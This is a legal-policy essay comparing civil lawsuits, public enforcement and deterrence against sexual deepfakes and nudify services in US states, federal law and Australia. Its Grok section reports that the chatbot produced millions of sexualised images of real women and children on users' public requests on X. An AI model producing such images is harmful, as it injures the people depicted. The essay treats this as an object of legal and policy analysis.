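California's 2019 law giving victims a right to sue, Civil Code section 1708.86, differs from the federal texts on several points. As first enacted, it allowed a claim against a person who creates and intentionally discloses a sexual deepfake if he knew or *reasonably should have known* that the person depicted had not consented. This is easier to prove than recklessness, because an honest but careless belief in her consent is no defence. Someone who passes on another person's fake is liable only if he actually knew she had not consented. Consent requires a signed agreement in plain language, and in most cases the signer has three business days to change her mind. A disclaimer on the video is no defence. The section exempts material of legitimate public concern and works of political or newsworthy value, but a fake is not newsworthy just because it depicts a celebrity.

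The plaintiff can claim her losses, including emotional distress, and the defendant's gains. Or she can ask for statutory damages, which the legislature originally set at $1,500 to $30,000 for each work, with a maximum of $150,000 for malice. The two maximums matched copyright law's until the 2025 amendment raised them to $50,000 and $250,000. The amendment also extended liability to people who knowingly facilitate the abuse, so a victim can sue the company behind a nudify service, and possibly a business that keeps supplying the service after receiving notice of what it does. She has three years to sue after she discovers the fake, or should have discovered it.

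Minnesota's 2023 statute, section 604.32, is narrower. It covers only people who disseminate a sexual deepfake knowing that the person depicted did not consent. However, its definition expressly includes both another person's intimate parts presented as the plaintiff's and artificially generated ones, which avoids the doubt about section 6851. The court can award a civil penalty of up to $100,000, and, unusually, the money goes to the plaintiff.

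| | Conduct that gives a claim | Sum available without proof of loss | Does it cover fakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law, 2022 | Disclosing | $150,000 | Uncertain |
| DEFIANCE Act, Senate text | Making; disclosing; soliciting and receiving; possessing with intent to disclose | $150,000, or $250,000 with assault, stalking or harassment | Yes |
| California, as amended in 2025 | Creating and disclosing; passing on; knowingly facilitating | $1,500 to $50,000 a work, or up to $250,000 with malice | Yes |
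| Minnesota, 2023 | Disseminating | Up to $100,000 | Yes |

States that want a ready-made text can use the *Uniform Civil Remedies for Unauthorized Disclosure of Intimate Images Act*. Its drafters thought the problem well suited to uniform state laws because so much of the abuse crosses state lines. But they described that abuse as the disclosure of "private, sexually explicit images", which suggests real photographs, so a state that adopts the text should say expressly that it covers fakes.

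### Why put the victim in charge?

Supporters of a private right of action usually argue first that it gives victims control. In a December 2024 letter to Congress, the AI-policy organisation Encode (2024) and co-signatories including the Sexual Violence Prevention Association and the National Education Association wrote that a civil remedy would return "power to the hands of victims". The Center for Democracy & Technology similarly wrote that the bill would help victims "retake control of their agency".

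The victim decides whether to sue, whom to sue, when to settle and on what terms. She might care less about money than about getting a sworn list of everyone who received the file. A lawsuit can produce that list, and she can drop the case once she has it.

A prosecutor cannot block a victim's lawsuit. The obstacles that ended Holly Jacobs's case in Florida and the 2024 prosecution in New York would not stop a claim under section 6851, which does not depend on the grade of an offence or the defendant's motive. Prosecutors can still affect the timing, because a judge may pause a civil case while a related prosecution is under way.

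Control is less useful to a victim who does not know whom to sue, and the Senate acknowledged in the bill's findings that victims may be unable to find out who made the fake. It is even less useful to someone in Hilton's position, because nobody can bring 100,000 lawsuits.

The rules of evidence also favour a plaintiff more than a prosecutor. The standard of proof is lower, which matters most when the defendant blames a hacker or a brother who shared his laptop. A criminal jury may not count a defendant's refusal to testify against him, but the Supreme Court held in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976) that the Constitution does not forbid that inference in a civil case. The plaintiff's lawyer can question him under oath before the trial and ask the judge to order an inspection of his phone. If he ignores the lawsuit, she can win by default. However, she can't use most of these tools until she knows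 the defendant's name and has a lawyer.

Lawsuits and criminal cases also differ in the money victims can get. Ocasio-Cortez, who has been the target of sexual deepfakes, told a press conference that removing images is not enough and that victims also need "recourse and restitution", according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026). Criminal courts can already order restitution, but it normally covers only documented losses, such as therapy bills. The Lancaster boys had to pay for counselling, but not for the humiliation itself.

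Statutory damages exist for injuries that are serious but hard to price. Suppose a woman's colleagues have all seen a fake video of her. She keeps her job, pays a therapist $2,000 and dreads going to work for a year. If she has to prove actual losses, the only firm number is $2,000, and few lawyers would take the case for a share of that. To claim more, she would have to describe her distress to strangers, and the defence would have good reason to ask for her therapist's notes and look for other causes of that distress. With a fixed sum set by statute, she would only need to prove what the defendant did.

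In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), a pilot with HIV sued under the Privacy Act for the distress he suffered when federal agencies unlawfully shared his records. The Supreme Court held that "actual damages" in that Act meant financial loss only, so he recovered nothing for his distress. The justices relied partly on a rule that protects the government from lawsuits, so judges need not read section 6851 in the same way when the defendant is a private person. But a plaintiff can avoid the risk that they will by claiming the section's fixed $150,000 instead of actual damages.

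Some of the most committed supporters of letting victims sue are groups that usually oppose restrictions on online speech. Fight for the Future calls the DEFIANCE Act a model of good AI legislation because it would help victims while keeping "online speech safe from censorship". Both Fight for the Future and the Center for Democracy & Technology had criticised the notice-and-removal duty in the Take It Down Act, fearing that platforms would delete lawful posts as a precaution. A lawsuit against the person who made an image gives platforms no such incentive. Semblen records that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, praised the DEFIANCE Act on the same ground.

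The bill also has industry support. The Software & Information Industry Association signed Encode's letter, and OpenAI, which makes image generators, has called the bill smart legislation that the House should pass, according to Semblen. Technology companies have an obvious reason to prefer a law that directs victims' lawsuits at users. Their support makes the law easier to pass, but it isn't evidence that the remedy works.

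### "A wide net of liability"

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, blocked the 2024 version on the Senate floor. She supported the bill's aim but objected to its "wide net of liability". She feared that platforms could face many frivolous suits over images they did not know they were hosting, and that the litigation would hold back American technology. Durbin replied that the bill imposed "no liability" on technology platforms and that nobody could be liable unless they knew of the lack of consent or recklessly disregarded it.

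Durbin was broadly right about the outcome, but he did not give the reason, which is that Section 230 would normally defeat a victim's suit against a platform. The text that the Senate later passed does not amend Section 230, but it does not exempt platforms either. It allows suits against "any person" who knowingly discloses a forgery, and disclosing includes making it accessible. A victim could argue that a social network knowingly discloses an image if it leaves the image up after she reports it. If Congress repealed the immunity in Section 230, Lummis's objection would become much stronger.

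Section 230 is less likely to protect services that generate fakes. A company whose app undresses people in photographs on request arguably "produced" the resulting images. It would probably answer that it did not knowingly produce any particular one. That defence is plausible when a user has tricked a general-purpose chatbot, but much less so when the business advertises that its app undresses women.

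Lummis preferred what she called the Cruz-Klobuchar bill, which became the Take It Down Act. That was an odd choice for someone worried about burdens on platforms, since that Act created the 48-hour removal duty and the DEFIANCE Act requires nothing of platforms. She did not block the later version of the DEFIANCE Act, though any single senator could have when it passed by unanimous consent.

The Center for Democracy & Technology took the opposite view of the bill's breadth. It thought the bill would probably be one of the rare content-based laws to survive strict scrutiny, because a plaintiff must prove a guilty state of mind about both the act and the lack of consent. However, it was assessing the 2024 text, which made the maker of a fake liable only if he intended to disclose it. The version that passed in 2026 also covers people who make a fake without intending to show it to anyone.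 That addition protects more victims, but the group's endorsement supports it less than the rest of the bill.

### Do fixed damages breed lawsuits?

Another objection is that fixed sums attract lawyers more interested in settlements than in injuries, because the sums add up across many plaintiffs. Suppose a company has done something technically unlawful to 10,000 people, none of whom lost any money, and a statute gives each of them $1,000. The company could owe $10 million. Even if the company had a 90% chance of winning, a rational manager would pay up to $1 million to settle, plus whatever the defence would have cost.

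Illinois has tested private lawsuits over biometric privacy for longer than almost anywhere else. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a case about a fourteen-year-old's thumbprint and a theme-park season pass, the Illinois Supreme Court held that plaintiffs do not need to prove any injury beyond the violation itself.

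Facebook later agreed to pay $650 million to settle claims over the face-recognition feature that suggested names for people in photographs. About 1.6 million users received roughly $400 each, and their lawyers received $97.5 million. Google agreed to pay $100 million and TikTok $92 million to settle other cases.

Then in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) the court held that a company commits a new violation with every scan. White Castle, whose employees used fingerprints to open their pay records, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for about 9,500 workers. The judges noted that under the statute a plaintiff "may" recover these sums, so trial courts could award less, and they invited the legislature to review the issue. In August 2024 the legislature amended the Act so that a company that repeatedly scans the same person by the same method owes that person at most one award.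 At $1,000 each, White Castle's 9,500 workers would then be owed about $9.5 million, close to the $9.4 million for which the company settled.

Defenders of the Act can also point to results. Facebook shut down its face-recognition system in 2021 and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates, although it cited wider public concern as its reason. In 2022 Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs of faces from the web, settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies in the United States. When legislators later amended the Act, they kept the right to sue and changed only how damages multiply.

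The comparison with deepfakes has limits. An Illinois employer could break the law through carelessness, repeating the same violation every morning against thousands of workers who had not noticed any harm. A person who makes a fake nude of a colleague acts deliberately and usually has one victim or a handful, too few for a large class action. Such people are also rarely rich, and lawyers who want quick settlements look for defendants who can pay. When Lummis spoke, the $150,000 federal remedy had been in force for twenty months, but she cited no example of an abusive suit under it.

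The danger is more realistic for companies. If a court decided that a nudify service "produced" its users' images, and 10,000 identifiable women sued, liquidated damages under the DEFIANCE Act would come to $1.5 billion. Many people would think such a business deserved to pay that much. They might hesitate if the defendant were a general image generator with imperfect filters, although the plaintiffs would then find it much harder to prove knowledge.

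Young defendants are a harder problem, because the bill has no exemption for minors and no lower award for a first offence. If each of the 59 girls in the Lancaster case won $150,000 from the boys, the total would be $8.85 million. If a court awarded that sum for each of the roughly 350 images, the total would be $52.5 million. The bill's wording fits one award per plaintiff better, but it does not rule out the larger figure, and the same ambiguity led to years of litigation in Illinois. Two fourteen-year-olds could not pay either sum, and they might still owe the money as adults, even after their juvenile records had disappeared.

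American courts enforce fixed sums against ordinary people. In 2012 a federal appeals court reinstated a $222,000 award against Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who had shared 24 songs online. The constitutional limit on such awards is loose, because the Supreme Court held in *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919) that an award is unlawful only if it is wholly disproportionate to the offence and obviously unreasonable.

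An innocent defendant also has reasons to settle. A man wrongly accused of making fake pornography might pay a few thousand dollars to avoid being publicly named, and the federal texts let a successful plaintiff, but not a successful defendant, recover legal fees.

Legislators can reduce these risks without giving up fixed damages. California sets a range of damages, so a judge can award less against a teenager who forwarded one picture than against a man who sold hundreds, and its statute ties each award to a work. Congress could adopt a similar range and, as Illinois eventually did, specify how many awards each plaintiff can receive. The drawback would be that a victim could no longer tell a lawyer at the outset exactly what her case is worth.

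## The case for leaving it to regulators and public lawyers

Louk thinks the main weakness of relying on prosecutions and private suits is that they leave the software available. If all 59 girls in the Lancaster case had sued the two boys and won, whatever software the boys used would still have been available to others. Each case usually deals with one user, while a popular nudify service has millions. Louk therefore wants public bodies to lead against the services themselves, with victims' suits complementing that work.

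Louk is one of the lawyers named on the San Francisco City Attorney's complaint in *People of the State of California v. Sol Ecom, Inc*, the best-known case of this kind, and so is not a neutral observer. But the argument does not depend on that case.

### What one victim cannot do

Louk's main example is a New Jersey teenager, known in court papers as Jane Doe, whose classmate made fake nudes from her Instagram photos in 2023. Unlike most victims, she found out who had done it, but police could not use what her school had gathered, the classmate and the witnesses refused to hand over their devices, and no charges followed. She sued the classmate in 2024, but ClothOff, the site that had made the images, kept running, and she later had to bring a separate suit against its elusive foreign operators.

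Most victims of deepfake nudes could not sue the website that made the images, because they do not know which one it was. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024), Yvonne Meré, the city's chief deputy attorney, said the images carry no marks that identify the website. A victim who sues a nudify service normally has to prove that it made the picture of her, but a public lawyer only has to prove that the service is breaking the law, and can do that from its advertising, its payment page and a few test images.

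Public lawyers can also put pressure on the ordinary companies that nudify services depend on. Louk cites an analysis of 85 such websites, which together drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. Amazon Web Services or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 54 let people sign in with a Google account. Even an operator who gives a false address in another country needs these companies, which have American offices and lawyers who answer letters. Victims can write to the companies too, but the companies will find it harder to ignore a city attorney who can sue them.

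### Sixteen websites

In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's elected city attorney, sued the operators of sixteen of the most visited nudify websites. His office had found that the sites received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, including about 26.9 million to ClothOff.

California had no statute at the time that expressly let a city sue a nudify service, so San Francisco City Attorney Chiu's office used the state's Unfair Competition Law. Because that law forbids any "unlawful" business practice, a business that breaks almost any other law also violates it. The city alleged that the operators had violated state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, child pornography and the sharing of intimate images without consent. In effect, it could rely on criminal statutes in a civil case, under the civil standard of proof and without a criminal prosecutor.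 It asked the court to take the sites down, bar the operators from running similar ones and impose civil penalties.

Victims would have had difficulty using the same law. Since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show that she lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and she can recover only what the defendant took from her. A woman whose photograph a stranger uploads has usually paid the website nothing. Public lawyers do not have to show such a loss, and they can seek up to $2,500 for each violation.

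The city first had to identify the operators it was suing, and in March 2025 it filed an amended complaint that named several of them and added more websites. Two months later a judge approved the first settlement, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Briver LLC, which had run two sites that could produce fake nudes of both adults and children, accepted a permanent ban on operating such websites and agreed to pay $100,000. The ban mattered more than the payment, which equals the maximum penalty for only forty violations at $2,500 each.

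A second agreed judgment followed on 19 December 2025. Chiu described the case's progress in an interview with Mantzarlis (2026), *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. By February 2026 the city had served court papers on eight defendants and was still trying to serve another, Gaofan Xu. Briver and Richard Tang had settled, and the city expected to win by default against three companies. Eleven of the original sixteen websites had shut down "at least in California".

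Most of the sites closed without a court judgment. When ten were already offline, only one defendant, Briver, had settled. Briver ran two sites, so at least eight had closed some other way. Chiu's office credited some domain registrars, the companies that register website addresses, with helping to take sites down. Some operators may have decided that Californian customers were not worth a lawsuit.

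Blocking a site only in California does not fully protect Californians, because a man in Nevada can still upload a photograph of a San Francisco schoolgirl. The settlements are stronger because they bind the operator. But an operator who never appears in court is unlikely to obey an order, and several of the sites were based in countries such as Estonia and Serbia. When the city sued, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explained in Fortune (2024) that it could win by default against absent defendants and take the order to domain registrars, web hosts and payment processors, which could close a site without the owner's cooperation.

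Chiu's suit showed that a city can do this work, though slowly. Eighteen months after filing, the city had closed about two-thirds of the sites it first targeted, but only two defendants had accepted a lasting ban.

### Suing the suppliers

Closing websites one at a time is discouraging because they are easy to replace. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies eleven kinds of technology that help people make, find or profit from intimate deepfakes, from training data and AI models to search engines, app stores and payment processors. When one app is removed, another can use the same suppliers. After Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, for example, many members moved to a dedicated website, MrDeepFakes.

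California's 2025 amendment, AB 621, applies to some of these suppliers. It covers knowingly facilitating, or recklessly aiding or abetting, the creation or disclosure of a sexual deepfake, and public lawyers can enforce it without going through the Unfair Competition Law.

A company that hosts thousands of websites will usually say it did not know what one of them was doing. Under AB 621, a victim or public lawyer can send the company evidence that a customer is running a deepfake pornography service. If the company does not cut the customer off within thirty days, the law presumes that the company is violating it too. Chiu's letters to intermediaries therefore carry more weight than they did in 2024, when registrars could choose whether to help.

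In July 2026 Chiu wrote to Apple and Google about thirteen apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's (TechSpot). The apps' makers mostly advertised them as face-swapping tools, but investigators found that they could put a person's face on an explicit image or generate a fake nude. Chiu accused both companies of aiding and abetting the sale of illegal deepfakes because they hosted the apps, processed the payments and took a share. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, adds that he gave them 28 days to contact the city and warned of civil penalties. Apple replied that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts.

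That was quick, but thirteen apps is a small start. In October Apple changed its rules to ban nudify apps expressly, including ones that pose as photo editors. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026), campaign director at the feminist organisation UltraViolet Action, points out that Apple's existing policies already prohibited them. Sherman also cites a later Wired investigation that found more than 400 apps in the two stores that people could use to make deepfakes. Some of those are presumably ordinary image editors with weak filters, and it would be harder to show that Apple or Google acted knowingly or recklessly in offering them.

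### The 48-hour duty

The federal government's civil effort has focused mainly on getting images removed. Since 19 May 2026, the notice-and-removal duty in the Take It Down Act has applied to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for user posts. Email and broadband providers are exempt, and whether the duty covers a private group chat may depend on the service.

If the classmate in the school case had posted the fake on a social network, the girl would have to send a signed request with her contact details, a description of the image and how to find it, and a statement of her good-faith belief that she did not consent to its publication. The network would then have 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about. She may have to send another request if someone crops the picture and posts it again.

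She does not need to know who made the image, hire a lawyer or persuade a prosecutor. Neither a conviction nor a damages award would help her that quickly. Researchers have also found that a platform may do very little unless the law requires it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes an earlier audit in which X removed nothing over three weeks after researchers reported non-consensual sexual images. When they reported copyright violations instead, X removed the images quickly. American copyright law already gave platforms a strong reason to respond, and the Take It Down Act is an attempt to create a similar one for intimate images.

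Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $53,088. If each ignored request counted as one violation, a platform that ignored a thousand could owe about $53 million. The Act protects platforms that remove too much in good faith but gives them no equivalent protection if they refuse a request, so civil-liberties groups expect wrongful removals.

The FTC began by sending letters on 11 May 2026 to remind major platforms of their obligations, according to the National Law Review. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by NCOSE, a campaign group against sexual exploitation, lists fifteen recipients, including Meta, Apple, TikTok, Discord and X. When the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can report a platform that ignores a valid request or has no process for making one. In September it published a guide for victims, *How to report a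 platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

The FTC also warned twelve companies that offer nudify tools because they appeared to have no process for victims to request the removal of images from their platforms. This is an awkward use of the Act, because the removal duty does not prohibit making fake nudes. A nudify service could add a complaint form, delete images on request and keep making new ones. It might also argue that it isn't a forum, since it delivers each picture privately to the customer.

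By early December 2026 the FTC does not appear to have sued any platform for missing the deadline. It can move quickly when it wants to. In October it persuaded a federal court to temporarily halt the activities of Digital Forensics, a company it accused of misleading victims of sexual extortion into paying for help (FTC, 2026). Six months is not long to investigate a large platform, and the letters may have led to changes that outsiders cannot see. But nobody has yet tested in court whether a platform will be penalized for ignoring a victim.

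### Grok

The hardest test of public enforcement so far involves Grok, a general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also works inside his social network, X. In December 2025 xAI let Grok edit images. People soon began replying to photographs of women on X with public requests for Grok to undress them or put them in a bikini, and Grok posted the results in the same thread.

Fontana and colleagues note that someone who wanted to make and spread a fake nude previously had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and post it elsewhere. On X, all of this happened in one public reply. The integration also removed one of the main obstacles to enforcement, because anyone could see which service had made the image and which account had asked for it.

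The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including images of children. Sherman gives a figure of 3.5 million *people*, but the article she links to gives a number of images, and users often requested several images of the same woman. "Sexualised" is also broader than the legal definition of an intimate image. A woman edited into a bikini has good reason to be angry, but the Take It Down Act generally covers only nudity and sexually explicit conduct.

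By 9 January 2026, X had begun limiting image generation by Grok on X to paying subscribers, according to a Wired report that Louk cites. Sexualised images continued to appear, and people could still make them in Grok's separate app and on its website. On 14 January California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. At about the same time, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Later that month, Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

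Data from Fontana and colleagues can be used to check how much of the problem remained. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they gathered about two million public conversations with Grok on X by sampling its most recent replies at random times of day. Grok had generated an image in about 50,000 of the conversations they could analyse. They used an AI model to identify sexualised images of real people made without consent, and checked its judgments against human annotators. They found such images in about 3% of the 50,000 conversations, or roughly 1,500. More than two-fifths of the requests involved removing clothing or increasing nudity. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals.

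The sample covers only public posts, and X may have deleted some images before the researchers saw them. There is no comparable figure for early January, so the study cannot show how much the changes reduced the abuse. It does show that the abuse continued throughout a period that began a month after X announced a fix and Bonta demanded one.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In March a Dutch court relied on European data-protection law to order X and Grok to stop producing non-consensual sexualised images. Louk notes that the order covered sexualised images that were not nude, including the bikini pictures that most American statutes miss.

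In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI, on 23 November 2026, ten months after Bonta's letter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, describes these as the first state lawsuits against the company, which implies that California had not yet brought one. Some of Grok's victims had filed their own suits by the spring, so private plaintiffs were faster here than any state. This counts against Louk's argument, although Louk treats Grok as an exception because the images were so easy to trace.

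Virginia's case is mainly about deception. Its attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the company promoted Grok as safe while failing to stop it from generating sexualised images of adults and children, according to the Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*. Jones said the suit sought justice for the "millions of Virginians" with X accounts who had been misled. Deception is a familiar claim in consumer law, and it may be easier to win than a claim about the images themselves. However, it treats misled users as the victims, and a woman who has never had an X account, but whose photograph someone else posted there, was not misled by anything the company told its users.

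### One man in Australia

The American cases all target companies. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a public regulator of online safety, has used civil proceedings against an individual.

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, posting an intimate image of someone without consent can lead to a civil penalty, and the Act's definition expressly covers altered images. The eSafety Commissioner can also order a person to remove such an image. In 2023 the Commissioner took Anthony Rotondo to the Federal Court for posting deepfake pornography of prominent Australian women on MrDeepFakes. Rotondo had replied to a removal notice that it meant nothing to him because he did not live in Australia. He then disobeyed court orders, and in December 2023 the court fined him A$25,000 for contempt. In September 2025 it ordered him to pay A$343,500 in civil penalties.

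This route combines some advantages of the others. The women did not have to hire lawyers or run the case, and the regulator did not have to prove its claims beyond reasonable doubt. The civil penalty also did not give Rotondo a criminal conviction. American prosecutors usually choose between a criminal charge and nothing, so a civil penalty would give officials a milder option when a charge seems excessive. California's public lawyers could now try something similar, since AB 621 lets them enforce the section that applies to individual makers.

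But the case took nearly two years against one man who made little attempt to hide what he had done, and no regulator could handle every school case this way. The penalties go to the government. A regulator is also no better able than a victim to collect from a judgment-proof defendant, so the size of the penalty is a poor guide to what Rotondo will pay.

### Who chooses the targets

Public lawyers decide which cases to bring, and their reasons can be arbitrary. Chiu told Mantzarlis that the San Francisco suit began when two of his senior litigators, both mothers of teenage daughters, read an article about girls whom classmates had targeted. He was surprised that no public authority had sued the websites before. The result was good, but a victim in another city would have had to rely on a similar coincidence.

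Politics may also influence the choice. State attorneys general and many city attorneys are elected, and both of those who sued SpaceX are Democrats (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). That doesn't make their claims weak, and a bipartisan group of 47 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to technology and financial companies in 2025 urging them to act against non-consensual images. But signing a letter is much easier than suing a company owned by one of the richest men in the world. Technology companies also have a stake in who holds these offices. Sherman reports that they spent more than ever on attorney general races in 2026, though without success.

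The federal removal duty is more vulnerable because only the FTC can enforce it. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both of the commission's Democratic members. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had long campaigned for laws against image-based abuse, warned that platforms close to the administration might feel free to ignore victims' requests, while others would fear selective punishment. There is little evidence either way so far, since the FTC sent X the same reminder as its competitors and does not seem to have sued anyone.

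Legislators can reduce the risk that a regulator will not act by giving enforcement power to several bodies. The Take It Down Act leaves state removal laws in force, so an attorney general in a state with such a law could act if the FTC would not. A private right of action, which Louk's proposal leaves in place, would protect most fully against this risk.

A regulator can also accidentally damage another remedy. In September 2025 the FTC settled a case against Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, which it had accused of doing little to block child sexual abuse material. In Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025), Pfefferkorn argues that such a settlement endangers criminal prosecutions. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but not searches a company chooses to make. If a government agency requires a company to look for illegal images, a defendant can argue that the company was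 acting for the government and needed a warrant, and a court that agreed could exclude the evidence. The prediction in the article's title that accused offenders "will walk free" is too confident, because judges would have to accept the argument first. But the risk is a good reason for agencies to consult prosecutors before they write such terms.

### Who gets the money, and who pays for the work

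Briver's $100,000 went to the city, and civil penalties under the Take It Down Act would go to the Treasury. A woman whose face appears in the images doesn't automatically receive anything in either case, and the public lawyer has no duty to ask what she wants.

This objection is serious, but the FTC can ask a court to compensate injured people as well as impose penalties, because the Act treats a breach of the removal duty as a breach of an FTC rule. The FTC would have to identify the victims, which is easier here than in the San Francisco case because each would have sent the platform a removal request with her name on it. Legislators could also copy Minnesota, which pays the civil penalty to the plaintiff. Without such a rule, public enforcement mostly benefits women whom the service has not yet harmed, and a mother whose daughter's image is already circulating might reasonably want more.

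The remaining difficulty is that enforcers have little money. The FTC has fewer than 1,500 staff, who also handle mergers, scams and privacy, and the removal duty applies to thousands of websites and apps. Under a new chair or a smaller budget, the agency could stop pursuing intimate-image cases even if the law stayed the same. San Francisco must spend penalties from its unfair-competition cases on consumer protection, but $100,000 in penalties would probably not pay for one experienced litigator for a year.

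States can share the cost of suing a rich defendant. In August 2026 a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general reached a $17 billion settlement with Meta, the largest ever with a big technology company. Small nudify companies offer no prospect of a settlement like that, and they are expensive to find. Chiu's office depended on taxpayers in a single city to fund that work, and he told Mantzarlis that "we need more people to take responsibility".

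## Does either remedy deter?

Chiu's office, like any prosecutor or victim's lawyer, can pursue only a small share of the people who make intimate deepfakes. Much of the value of a criminal ban or a private right of action therefore depends on how many people the threat of a case deters.

### The arithmetic of a threat

Economists who study deterrence compare a wrongdoer's gain with his expected sanction, which is the probability of a sanction multiplied by its size. A man with a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 faces an expected sanction of $100. If he cares only about the average result, he will go ahead whenever the wrong is worth more than $100 to him.

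To make wrongdoers bear all the harm they cause, courts must set damages at the harm divided by the probability that a wrongdoer is held liable. Suppose an act does $10,000 of harm and victims successfully sue one wrongdoer in four. If courts award $10,000, wrongdoers pay $2,500 on average, so courts must award $40,000. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Makers of intimate deepfakes usually have such a chance, so on this view awards should far exceed the harm to a single victim. The federal statute does not tie its $150,000 in damages to an estimate of that chance.

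An example with invented numbers shows where the rule fails. Suppose one maker in a thousand loses a lawsuit and the court awards $150,000. A maker who can pay has an expected sanction of $150. A maker worth $5,000 can lose only that much, so his expected sanction is $5. Suppose instead that one maker in a thousand goes to prison for six months, and that the poorer man would dread this as much as losing $50,000. His expected sanction is then $50, ten times what it was under the lawsuit. The last column of the table shows the effect of raising the chance to one in twenty.

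| Sanction (all figures invented) | What the maker stands to lose | Expected sanction at 1 in 1,000 | Expected sanction at 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 award against a maker who can pay | $150,000 | $150 | $7,500 |
| $150,000 award against a maker worth $5,000 | $5,000 | $5 | $250 |
| Six months in prison for a maker worth $5,000 | The equivalent of $50,000 | $50 | $2,500 |

If the victim's harm was $50,000 and the chance of being held liable is one in a thousand, the rule calls for an award of $50 million. That might worry a company, but a man with $5,000 can't pay $150,000 or $50 million. This is the economic version of Delfino's point about judgment-proof defendants, and it gives criminal law a real advantage. But prison terms are also limited. At the same one-in-a-thousand odds, a six-month sentence amounts to an expected punishment of a little over four hours, and the two-year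 federal maximum to less than a day.

The example understates the deterrent effect of lawsuits in some respects. A court can often take part of a defendant's wages for years, and American bankruptcy law generally does not cancel debts for wilful and malicious injury, so a poor man of twenty could lose future wages as well as his savings. He would also have to pay a lawyer and explain the case to his family. The two probabilities are also unlikely to be equal, because police and victims often pursue different people.

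### Likely or severe?

Real offenders seem to care more about the chance of facing a sanction than about its size, although in this arithmetic a legislature gains as much by doubling either one. Criminologists have long held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews the evidence and concludes more specifically that the certainty of apprehension deters, and that the severity of what follows matters much less. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a fact sheet from the research arm of the US Department of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment", but it draws on an essay by Nagin, so it is not independent support. An older version of the fact sheet quotes Nagin's warning that the size of deterrent effects ranges "from none to seemingly very large".

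Deterrence depends on how likely offenders think a penalty is, which may be far from the true likelihood. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025), a social psychologist's account of the research, concludes that this perceived certainty matters most. Tyler adds that researchers regard deterrence as an expensive way to achieve small gains in compliance, and that other approaches can do as well or better for less.

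If this is right, some of the most contested features of the new statutes matter less for deterrence than they seem to. The DEFIANCE Act's increase in damages from $150,000 to $250,000 in the worst cases and the Take It Down Act's longer maximum sentences for images of minors both make the consequences more severe. A private right of action could deter more because it would let victims, as well as local prosecutors, bring cases. That only works if victims sue and potential makers hear about it.

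The rule of dividing harm by the probability of being caught also looks weaker, because it relies on a very large sanction to make up for a very small chance. A person who thinks nobody will catch him has little reason to care how large the award would be. A company, by contrast, has lawyers and accountants who can calculate its potential liability, and Illinois's biometric law shows that large potential awards can get a company's attention.

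Most of this evidence comes from ordinary crime and policing, so it does not show how people respond to the prospect of a lawsuit over an image. A solicitor's letter may or may not frighten someone as much as a visit from the police.

### After the House vote

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) is the most direct test of how people responded to the new federal crime. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had already indicated he would sign. On 5 May the large deepfake site MrDeepFakes closed, and its operators blamed the permanent withdrawal of a critical service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as a single shock and tested whether it reduced activity elsewhere.

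They counted weekly posts on three other forums for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025, including 23 weeks after the shock. One forum was a section for sexual requests on 4chan, a largely unmoderated message board. They read a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, and 86% asked for fake sexual images of real people, mostly private individuals such as girlfriends, wives, colleagues and classmates. They withheld the names of the other two forums to avoid sending them visitors.

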